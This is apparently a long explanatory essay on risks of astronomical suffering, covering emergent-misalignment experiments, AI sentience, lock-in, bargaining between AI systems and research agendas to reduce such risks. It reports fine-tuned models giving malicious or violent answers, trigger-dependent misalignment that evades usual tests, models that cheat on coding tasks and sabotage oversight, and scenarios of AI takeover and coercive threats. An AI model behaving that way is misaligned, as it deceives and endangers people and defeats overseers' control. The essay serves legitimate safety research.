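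Knutsson accepts that engineers could create beings with more intense pleasure and pain than ours, but disputes the symmetry between the two. One difficulty is again that pleasure and pain have no obvious common unit. If we define a unit of each as the most that one joule can produce, equal efficiency is true by definition, and people can still disagree about how many units of pleasure make up for one of pain. If we instead call the two equal when we are morally indifferent between them, equal efficiency depends partly on our values. Shulman's argument then can't persuade someone who thinks the worst pain a joule can produce matters far more than the best pleasure.

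There may also be no intense pleasure to match intense pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* cites Epicurean views that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If we mainly seek relief from needs and desires, no state is better than perfect contentment. The earlier example of putting up with a sore thumb for a joy counts against this view too.

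Studies of humans and animals can't settle what a digital mind would feel, and researchers have begun to question AI systems directly. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of such work, describes a study in which Ren and colleagues gave language models records of two past interactions and asked which had made them happier. Larger models answered more consistently. But Ren and colleagues claim to have measured only "functional" pleasure and pain, and consistent answers don't show whether a model feels anything, or how intensely.

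## How likely outcomes worse than extinction are

Nobody has ever seen astronomical suffering, so any estimate of its likelihood has to start from the ways it could happen. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these into three types. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. In agential s-risks, somebody causes it on purpose. Natural s-risks can occur without a powerful agent. Baumann's examples are informed guesses and might cover only a small part of the danger, because some s-risks may be as hard to foresee now as the atomic bomb was for a medieval scholar.

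### Side effects, cruelty and wild nature

Work is the simplest incidental case. A civilization spread over many star systems would need vast amounts of computation. If sentient digital minds did the work most cheaply, their owners might tolerate the minds' misery as slaveholders tolerated that of slaves. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni says the likelihood of this depends partly on how hard it is to design minds that do the same work without suffering. If it is very easy, this kind of s-risk is unlikely, but if it is hard, somebody has to care enough to pay the extra cost. Baumann suspects that it may be hard because evolution's use of pain suggests that negative signals make learning more efficient. But a program can often learn the same behavior from rewards that are all positive, so his argument is weak.

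Simulations could also cause suffering incidentally. An AI might simulate the evolution of life in great detail to predict how alien civilizations behave before it meets any. A simulation faithful enough to be useful could contain generations of animals that feel hunger and fear, and removing those feelings would take effort and might make the prediction less accurate. Baumann also lists entertainment, since violent games could cause harm if their characters were able to feel.

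Agential s-risks begin with cruel or vengeful rulers. Few people want suffering for its own sake, but many think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and hatred of other groups has led to many atrocities. Sadistic people also tend to be skilled at manipulation, so they may be unusually good at gaining power. With advanced technology, a cruel or vengeful ruler could stay in power indefinitely and punish far more victims than any past dictator.

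AI systems could also cause suffering on purpose without valuing it. If two of them had conflicting goals and failed to reach a deal, one might, as a tactic, harm what the other cared about. This could happen even though a compromise would have been better for both, as it has in many human wars. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the deliberate creation of suffering in such conflicts as the Center on Long-Term Risk's primary concern.

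A near miss is an AI that does more harm than one with unrelated goals because its goals are almost right. An AI that cared about sentient minds but had a flawed idea of happiness might create as many minds as it could, all of them miserable. DiGiovanni classifies near misses as agential because the AI would pursue states that amount to suffering, even though its designers wanted the opposite.

Wild animals make up most of the sentient beings on Earth, and many of them die of hunger, disease or predation. Similar suffering on a vast number of other planets would be a natural s-risk. If people spread wildlife to other planets, Baumann counts the resulting suffering as incidental, because they would want the living landscapes and not the suffering in them. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than the other types, because we have seen no sign of alien life and have little reason to expect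 a new natural source of suffering. DiGiovanni is less reassured, since billions of planets in our galaxy may be able to support life, and we could not detect animals without technology. But any suffering already out there will continue if humanity dies out, so it doesn't make human survival worse than extinction, even though it can make the universe worse than an empty one.

### Reasons to expect a very low chance

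80,000 Hours points out that most agents want to be happy and avoid suffering, and people may have strong incentives to prevent the worst futures. Digital workers may not have to suffer. Some researchers expect that engineers could design them to be happy, and that they would be more efficient than biological minds.

Deliberate cruelty by an AI also looks unlikely because, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue, few possible goals are terrible. Most goals, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, have nothing to do with suffering.

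Even if great suffering arises in one corner of a flourishing galaxy, the future as a whole usually isn't worse than extinction.

### Many paths, and a precedent

Gloor replies that the paths are separate, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. If ten independent paths each had a 1% chance of leading to an outcome worse than extinction, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

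The paths probably share causes, though. A civilization that is careless about digital workers may also be careless about simulations. If the ten paths always occurred together, the total would be only 1%. The total also depends on guesses about each path. If each path's true probability were 0.01%, ten independent paths would add up to about 0.1%. Gloor's reply is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks because each story about them sounds far-fetched, but it gives no reason to think that the total is large.

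Factory farming is stronger evidence. It grew to its present size although hardly anybody wanted the animals to suffer, so we can't infer from people's good intentions that there will be little suffering. The animals have no say in how farmers treat them, and digital workers might not have any say in their treatment either. Factory farming isn't itself an s-risk by Baumann's definition, which requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now.

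Factory farming is a limited precedent. Cultivated meat may eventually end the demand for farmed animals, and technology would then have removed a harm it made possible. Factory farming also provides no evidence about how much happiness would exist alongside the suffering in a much larger civilization. It is stronger evidence for a substantial chance of an s-risk in the broad sense than for a substantial chance of a future worse than an empty one.

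Near misses, in which an AI's goals end up close to human values but not quite right, weaken the argument from the range of possible goals. Developers try to give an AI human values, which include a strong concern about suffering, rather than choosing its goals at random. If a system can recognize suffering in order to prevent it, one more mistake is enough to make it seek suffering instead.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2019. DiGiovanni reports that the company meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug caused the model to learn to produce as much of that text as possible. The case shows that a training error can reverse a goal rather than just distort it. But one case among a great many training runs is little evidence of how often that happens. The stakes were also low, because the model could only write text and its developers could correct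 it. For the same error to cause astronomical suffering, it would have to go unnoticed until the AI was too powerful to stop.

### What the estimates measure

The few published estimates concern different things. Drescher, a writer on the forum LessWrong, offers a wild guess that the chance of an s-risk is about a tenth of the chance of a multipolar takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capabilities that leaves several powerful AI systems in competition. If that takeoff had a 50% chance, the chance of an s-risk would be 5%. Drescher reasons that a conflict needs at least two sides. This reasoning leaves out near misses and suffering digital workers, which a single AI could cause.

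Gloor's best-known estimate is that, if space settlement happens, a future with close to the greatest possible happiness is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures with much less. Gloor first estimated about 100 times, but lowered the figure because other people are more optimistic. Gloor might raise the chance of a near-ideal future to as much as 10% if, for instance, many countries banned factory farming within a couple of decades.

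| Source | What the estimate concerns | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than human extinction | Very low, and much lower than extinction |
| Daniel | Severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far | Not much less likely than extinction through AI |
| Drescher | S-risks, mainly from conflict between AI systems | A tenth of the chance of a multipolar takeoff |
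| Tomasik | Humans or their successors causing more suffering than they reduce, if they settle space | About 70% |
| Gloor | Near-ideal futures compared with much less happy ones, if space settlement happens | About 40 times less likely |

Only 80,000 Hours directly estimates how likely outcomes worse than extinction are, and it gives no number. A future can have much less happiness than the best possible one and still be very good, so Gloor's 40 to 1 is not a forecast of terrible futures. Gloor considers futures that contain almost nothing but suffering to be very rare as well. Tomasik's 70% leaves out happiness. The five views are largely compatible, though there is some tension between Daniel's and that of 80,000 Hours.

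Even if we had a single probability for outcomes worse than extinction, it would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Suppose we knew that, out of every 100 futures in which humanity survives, 50 would have 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, 40 would have 20, 9 would have 3 and 1 would have 0.5.

| Exchange rate | Share of surviving futures worse than an empty one |
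|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

Two people who accept the same forecast could therefore disagree about the chance of an outcome worse than extinction, with one putting it at 1% and the other at 50%. Someone who calls the chance very low has probably assumed both a fairly happy future and a moderate exchange rate between happiness and suffering.

### Models that turn malicious

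Researchers can test how easily training produces malice in present AI systems, though they can't test a superintelligence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and argued for wiping out humanity. A model trained on secure code did none of this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

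*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were malicious on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly malicious. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The team also used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers instead of giving it examples to copy. Models that earned high scores for bad answers became malicious too. Because a score carries so little information, the team suggests that the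 malicious pattern may already have been in the model and training only had to strengthen it.

They looked for that pattern inside GPT-4o and found a feature, a recurring form of internal activity, that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models less malicious. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behavior on their tests.

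Malice may be extremely rare among all possible goals, but language models learn from human writing, in which malicious characters aren't rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes malicious personas as an especially worrying failure for s-risks. It also reports unpublished work on whether AI systems become spiteful in general when trained on games that one side can win only at the other's expense.

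### How common and how deep the effect is

Later studies found that models differ greatly in how they respond to such training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became significantly more misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. In most of the affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the wider misbehavior appeared, so stopping training early would have prevented it.

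Other training data had much stronger effects. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, although the test questions, which were about harm and safety, were close to the training topic. Training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

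The broadest comparison appeared in November 2026. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 sets of data and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on subjects outside the training data. They scored each change as a share of the room there was for the model to get worse:

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived people in 50% of answers before training and 70% afterwards, the score would be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for a model with 14 billion parameters to 0.001 for one with 27 billion. Deception rose most consistently, though negligibly in the 27-billion-parameter model. That model's low score may not mean it is especially safe, because the training method left parts of most of its layers unchanged.

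Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, because the largest model in the November study had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code. Small models are evidently susceptible too, and it would be rash to assume that much larger ones are immune.

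Researchers also disagree about what the models learn. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a model switches to an evil persona. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, and found that closer prompts drew more malicious answers after training. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Distance made no such difference when they instead told models to play an evil character. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half.

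This disagreement matters for s-risks because an AI with a malicious character would probably remain malicious in situations unlike any in its training, such as deciding what to build around distant stars. If malice instead weakens as situations differ more from the training data, we can learn less about such decisions from today's experiments. OpenAI and Li et al. could both be partly right, since a model might have a malicious pattern that only some prompts activate.

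Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found such selective behavior. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a malicious answer when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Malicious answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the instructions asked for answers in a coding format, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. So a model can pass the usual tests and still turn malicious in circumstances the testers did not think of.

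### From malicious answers to astronomical suffering

The experiments test what models say or recommend, mostly in short answers. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors, none of which is a lasting wish for others to suffer. The closest are abusive content and anti-human sentiment, but an AI that wanted humans dead would be an extinction risk and not necessarily an s-risk. Most of the training data was also deliberately bad. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad malice.

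One of Schreiber and Goldstein's examples comes closer to what people who work on s-risks fear. They asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it with ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code completed it with hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life before shooting them. The training data didn't mention betrayal or revenge.

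Their results also resemble the worry about near misses. Models that were initially better aligned got worse by more (a correlation of −0.60), even after the researchers controlled for model size. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that this might mean only that some models react more strongly to any further training. Models that start out better aligned also have more room to get worse.

To see how much the evidence should change an estimate, suppose that the chance of an AI takeover is 20%, that one takeover in 100 involves an AI with a lasting malicious character, and that one such AI in ten wants suffering on a vast scale. The chance of astronomical suffering by this path is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.02%. Someone who concluded from these experiments that malicious characters are ten times as common as they had thought should raise the figure to 0.2%, which is still a hundredth of the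 chance of a takeover. The experiments don't provide evidence about how the other two numbers should change.

### Whether AI systems can suffer

An AI without feelings could still be cruel, but only to beings that can suffer. If digital minds can't suffer, the main remaining risks are the suffering of animals on other planets and of humans under a permanent tyranny.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. Some think a mind made of any material could be conscious if it had the right organization. Others think consciousness requires a living body, or processes found only in living things. Consciousness, the capacity for any experience at all, may also not be enough for suffering, which requires experiences that feel bad. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues judged in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (August 2024) that the AI systems of the time were probably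 not conscious, but that nobody had a reliable way to tell.

Models have become far more capable since then, but that isn't evidence that they feel anything. The newer tests by Ren and colleagues don't settle whether they do, because a system that has learned from human descriptions of pain can describe pain well even if it feels none. There is no good evidence that current AI systems suffer, and no test that could rule it out.

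This uncertainty lowers estimates of s-risks less than one might expect. A 50% chance that digital minds can suffer halves the probability of every path that depends on them, which is a small correction when estimates differ by factors of ten or a hundred. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would have to divide the probability of those paths by a hundred. Gloor considers a figure of 5% or lower hard to defend, because most philosophers of mind think that digital sentience is possible. But even if it is possible, the minds that engineers actually build may not be sentient.

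The risk also depends on whether people believe AI systems are conscious. Fernandez and colleagues compared four futures, in which AI systems are or are not conscious and society does or does not believe they are. They judged the worst to be the one where AI systems are conscious but society believes they aren't, because people could then cause suffering on an unprecedented scale without knowing it. Incidental s-risks are also most likely in this future, because owners who believe their digital workers feel nothing have no reason to pay for a design that spares them pain.

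## Whether work done now can lower the risk

Even a fairly likely s-risk would be a poor problem to work on if nobody could make it less likely. Most of the suffering would happen thousands or millions of years from now, and few things people do today last that long. Suppose campaigners win a law that protects digital minds, and each year there is a 1% chance that a later government repeals it. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If the yearly chance of repeal were one in a million, the law would have a 99.9% chance of lasting that long.

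DiGiovanni therefore argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide that an intervention is useful only if it causes a change that would not have happened anyway and that change lasts.

### How values could become permanent

In a 2021 defense of longtermism, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that the influence of present actions need not fade over time if the world is about to enter a state that persists. Extinction is the clearest example of such a state. Another is lock-in, in which certain values or rulers gain control and keep it for a very long time.

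No regime has so far kept the same values in force indefinitely, because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and rivals overthrow them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI with human-level abilities could remove these causes of change. An AI doesn't age, and it can keep exact copies of its goals in many places and repair any that become corrupted. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of an error at the same point, two or more will be wrong there only about 0.03% of the time, and more copies make a lasting error even rarer. AI systems that do the work of officials, soldiers and police could then enforce the same values for millions of years.

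An AI could also start a lock-in by itself to protect its goals. It would need the skill to pass them on intact and enough power to stop people and rival AIs from interfering. Present models don't seem to have such fixed goals, since training on a few hundred harmless examples undid the malice that OpenAI's researchers had trained into GPT-4o. So there may still be time to influence what AI systems want, but later training could also undo whatever today's researchers achieve.

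### Cluelessness and unawareness

Lock-in would make our influence last, but we would still need to know which actions lower the risk. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguished a harmless kind of ignorance from a serious one. If you help someone across the road, you slightly delay the traffic, which may change who meets whom and which children are born. But you have no reason to think these effects are worse if you help than if you don't, so you can ignore them. The serious kind arises when there are reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For instance, research on how AI systems bargain might prevent a war between them, or it might help one of them make more effective threats.

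One response is to leave the hardest decisions to later generations, who will know more, and to put them in a better position to act. But that still requires knowing what would help them. DiGiovanni's guide suggests a norm against actions that risk immense suffering, which might be useful in many different futures.

DiGiovanni has since become much more doubtful. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so we can't assign them probabilities and take an average. We also can't trust an overall hunch that a strategy is good, because it isn't precise enough to account for everything we have failed to think of. On this view, the expected value of a strategy is a wide range instead of a single number, and the ranges for different strategies overlap so much that we can't rank them.

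Suppose our evidence allows a project to be worth anything between −40 and +60 compared with doing nothing. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit makes the range −39 to +61, so we still can't tell whether the project is better than doing nothing. If its good and bad effects had balanced exactly, the extra unit would have made it better. So we can't dismiss unknown effects by saying that they probably cancel out.

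Some critics reply that a rational person's probabilities should be exact. Every project then has a single expected value, so there is always an answer about whether to pursue it. This avoids paralysis, but if two equally careful people could defend values of −10 and +15 on the same evidence, it is hard to see why either should act on their own figure with much confidence. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, a 2026 contest notice, said that DiGiovanni's argument had so far received little public response and no definitive critique.

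Another option is to act only on the effects we understand. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing a decision on the beneficiaries we are not clueless about and setting the others aside. Its coauthors include DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025. The paper concludes that this method favors helping beings in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. It also discusses the method's main weakness, which is that it can rank option A above B, B above C, and C above A.

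If they are right, the case for s-risk work weakens more than the case for extinction work, because nearly all the victims of an s-risk would live in the future that this method sets aside. The argument from unawareness is the most serious objection to the premise that s-risks can be reduced, and it comes from people who have spent years trying to reduce them. It is weaker if lock-in is close and the harmful trait is easy to recognize. For example, we need few forecasts to prefer that the first AI able to take over the world not be sadistic.

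### Cooperation between AI systems

Conflict between AI systems is one of the main ways suffering could be used as a weapon. Researchers in cooperative AI look for the causes of such conflict and for design changes that would remove them. For example, two AI systems might fail to agree because each misjudges the other's strength, and a trustworthy way to disclose information could help. They might also have different ideas of a fair deal because separate companies trained them, in which case the companies could agree on common standards in advance.

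Advanced AI systems may be able to make commitments that others can check, perhaps by handing a negotiation to a program with fixed instructions. That could help them cooperate, since one could promise to keep a bargain on the condition that the other made the same promise. But DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) that commitments can also cause conflict. If two AIs, neither yet able to see what the other has done, each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, no peaceful division can satisfy both.

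The agenda concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained without the change. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two sides each choose to dare or swerve. The table shows each side's result, with the first side's listed first.

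| Choices | Ordinary game | After both sides change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the new rules, each side writes "dare" or "swerve", and binding commitments determine the outcome. The improvement is possible because the second side can also concede, which gives the first side 8 and itself nothing. It would never do this in the ordinary game, because swerving always gives it more. But 8 is more than their combined total in any other outcome, so they can agree that the second side will concede and the first will compensate it. If they write "dare" and "swerve", the first side pays 3, which leaves 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both really dare and 7 in 12 that both swerve, which averages −2 each.

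Every result in the last column is half the old one, plus 2.5. The change therefore gives neither side a reason to be more or less aggressive. In both versions, a side should dare only if it puts the chance that the other will dare below one in six.

Making failure less bad could do harm if nothing else changes. Suppose the two sides improved the result of a collision from −9 to −2 and left the other results alone. Daring would then be the better choice whenever the chance that the other side dares is below two in five. If each side dares just often enough to leave the other indifferent, the chance of a collision rises from about 3% to 16%, and the average result for each side falls from 2.67 to 2.2. Under the full change, the chance of a collision stays at about 3% and the average rises to 3.83.

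DiGiovanni describes a case closer to what s-risk researchers fear. Two parties are negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One will demand half of the influence, and the other will demand 80% and set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. In the safe version, both parties keep their demands but agree in advance that, if talks fail, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. They may still fight, but they have ruled out the worst result without either gaining an advantage in the talks. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) call this kind of arrangement renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

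### Giving an AI something harmless to lose

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that one side can set up by changing its own AI. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against him unless he leaves the market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. On a larger scale, an AI that cared about sentient beings might have a surrogate goal that drew threats away from them.

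The team tested this on language models with 101 scenarios, each pairing a harmful threat with an equally expensive harmless one. The aim was for a model to give in to both equally often. A simple instruction worked poorly, but further training on examples and a procedure that uses the model three times both worked much better. In that procedure, the model first decides whether a threat is of the harmless kind. If it is, the model rewrites it as the corresponding harmful threat, then answers the rewritten version without seeing the original. Because the last step doesn't reveal that the real threat is harmless, that fact can't make the model less likely to give in. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

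These tests were simple. The model could only give in or refuse, and the team did all its further training on GPT-3.5, which is far behind current systems. Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money, and if both threats are equally effective, she might still choose the harmful one. To discourage that, Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, but this could provoke a rival who doesn't understand the arrangement.

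Safe improvements may be available quite often in principle. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes and found many more improvements when the players could pay each other than with earlier methods. But payments also gave players more to disagree about when they had to choose among several improvements. The method also assumes that players can keep binding promises and transfer value without loss or limit, which would be hard for rivals close to war.

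The biggest doubt about this research may be whether anyone needs to do it now, since clever AI systems should find a safe improvement themselves if it benefits everyone. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but worries that people or early AI systems could prevent this by mistake. For example, if developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval and a war then kills all humans, the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no humans are left to approve them. A developer who mainly fears a takeover may hesitate to add any exception, since a misaligned AI might look for ways to abuse it.

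### Shaping the characters that models adopt

The Center on Long-Term Risk also tries to prevent AI systems from becoming cruel. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* focuses on spitefulness, sadism and a desire to punish. It treats these as parts of a persona, a set of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Strengthening one trait may strengthen others, which is how the center explains emergent misalignment. The center wants AI to be aligned, but if that fails, it would prefer an AI that is indifferent to people to a malicious one. Its *A case for model persona research* claims that preventing malicious personas probably reduces extinction risk as well.

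The best-known method to come out of this work is inoculation prompting. During training, developers instruct the model to show a trait they don't want it to learn, and they leave that instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on such answers normally learns both habits. When each training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals often but still answered in English.

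They then tried it on three datasets that make models broadly malicious. One consisted only of odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The same added sentence, which told the model it was a malicious, evil assistant, greatly reduced malicious answers in all three cases, although a few remained. The models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction to be evil makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. In support of this, a similar-sounding instruction that didn't mention the bad behavior had no such effect.

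The AI company Anthropic has used the method in training its own models, where it also reduced emergent misalignment. But inoculation can leave the bad character in place and change only when it appears. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked for its name in the format of those 90 answers, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Four of these never called themselves Hitler, and three did so at most 1% of the time. But the rate in the successfully inoculated models was close to 100% when the researchers repeated the training instruction, and it was also substantial when they told the models never to adopt an unexpected character.

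On general questions, inoculation reduced malicious answers from 11% to 6%, but repeating the instruction raised them to 13%. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and the Hitler persona returned only when the researchers used almost the same words again. Training a model on its own answers also helps. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation instruction made GPT-4.1 malicious 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

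Later studies found the same weakness and began to explain it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version in which a newly invented word marks the bad examples. Telling the model that it was in quarantine raised misalignment, even though this hint only resembled the training instruction and left out the invented word. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt brings back more of the bad behavior if it puts the model into an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produced. Developers might be able to use this similarity to search for dangerous prompts before release.

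Halving the rate of malicious answers is useful in an ordinary product, even if some prompts can undo the improvement. It is much less reassuring in an AI that might hold lasting power, because a single unforeseen trigger could then be enough to cause a disaster.

### Keeping cruel people from power

An AI that does exactly what it is told would be dangerous if a sadist controlled it. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued for reducing long-term risks from malevolent people, meaning those high in traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and sadism. DiGiovanni's guide lists measures that could help, including better protection of AI models against theft, checks and balances inside AI companies, and stable democracies. DiGiovanni suggests that reducing these risks may be easier than influencing AI, because we understand other people better than we understand future machines.

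Success in AI alignment makes this work more important. Suppose there is a 1% chance that whoever controls the first superintelligence is malevolent. If the chance that the AI obeys its controller rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of an obedient AI with a malevolent controller rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. Better security and limits on personal power would lower that chance, and many people who have never heard of s-risks already want both.

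### Concern for digital minds

If future decision-makers cared about the suffering of digital minds, they would be less likely to build industries that depend on it. Campaigns to widen the range of beings people care about could therefore prevent several kinds of s-risk, including some nobody has foreseen.

Campaigns to increase concern for digital minds could also make things worse, because people who value these minds may want to create more of them. If greater concern halved the share of miserable minds from 2% to 1% but tripled the total number of minds, there would be 50% more miserable minds than before. Such campaigns could also make a near miss more harmful.

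Campaigns for suffering-focused ethics may provoke opponents to campaign just as hard for other values, which would waste both sides' efforts. They may also attract people who take drastic action based on a crude calculation. A norm against creating suffering seems safer than general enthusiasm for digital minds, because it gives nobody a reason to create more of them.

### When alignment work backfires

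Better alignment should reduce some s-risks because it makes a takeover by an indifferent AI less likely. But DiGiovanni doubts that alignment work reliably reduces s-risks. An aligned AI might serve a cruel ruler or fill space with sentient life without preventing its suffering, and partial success might produce a near miss.

Near misses can outweigh the benefits even if they are rare. Suppose an AI with unrelated goals would cause 1 unit of suffering and an aligned one half a unit. A research program lowers the chance of unrelated goals by 10 percentage points, raising the chance of alignment by 9 points and the chance of a near miss by 1. The program increases expected suffering if a near miss causes more than 5.5 units. If a near miss causes 1,000 units, the program reduces expected suffering only if fewer than one in 2,000 of the failures it prevents become near misses.

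Nobody knows these numbers, and AI companies will try to align their systems whatever s-risk researchers decide, so a more useful question is which kinds of alignment work to support. Gloor, for example, prefers AI that people can correct. Developers could also teach an AI not to make or carry out cruel threats, and try to design its goals so that no single error makes it try to cause suffering.

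### Deciding when to act

Because so many interventions can backfire, the Center on Long-Term Risk has begun work on "strategic readiness", which its *2025 Plans* describe as finding out when and how an intervention reliably reduces s-risks. The methods include forecasting near-term AI progress, planning for different scenarios and modeling what an intervention would do in each. For example, a way of training models to be less spiteful might do little good if developers adopted it years before they settled on the design of the systems that matter.

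At the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had developed tools for judging whether its work might make things worse, but that much of this research was not public. In 2026 it planned to study under what conditions its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements would be safe to apply, and to watch for events that would signal it was time to act. The center is small, and two of its leaders left in 2025. It was trying to raise $400,000 and hoped to hire one to three researchers for its experiments and one for strategic readiness.

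In August 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk listed personas and safe Pareto improvements as its two current research agendas. The agenda on safe Pareto improvements, from April, includes tests of whether AI models recommend rash commitments and a pitch to AI companies not to accidentally rule out such improvements. It also includes preparations for AI systems to take over some of the research, although DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. Because the work on strategic readiness is unpublished, outsiders can't tell how well the center has addressed its own worries about backfiring.

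### Averting the worst or securing the best

The research on conflict and personas gives some support to Althaus and Gloor's claim that the worst outcomes may be easier to avert than the best are to bring about. Researchers don't have to settle what a good future looks like to make an AI less spiteful. Two rivals who agree on nothing else can both prefer that any war between them be fought without doomsday devices. Partial success would also help, because replacing a sadistic AI with an indifferent one could prevent nearly all the suffering, though it wouldn't create happiness.

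But a simpler aim isn't always easier to achieve. The experiments so far concern language models that answer short questions, and none shows that anyone has lowered the chance of astronomical suffering. Researchers also get little feedback, because if an s-risk never happens, they can't tell whether they prevented it. People working toward a great future have this problem too, but those trying to prevent a takeover in the next few years can at least test whether current AI systems deceive their developers or resist correction.

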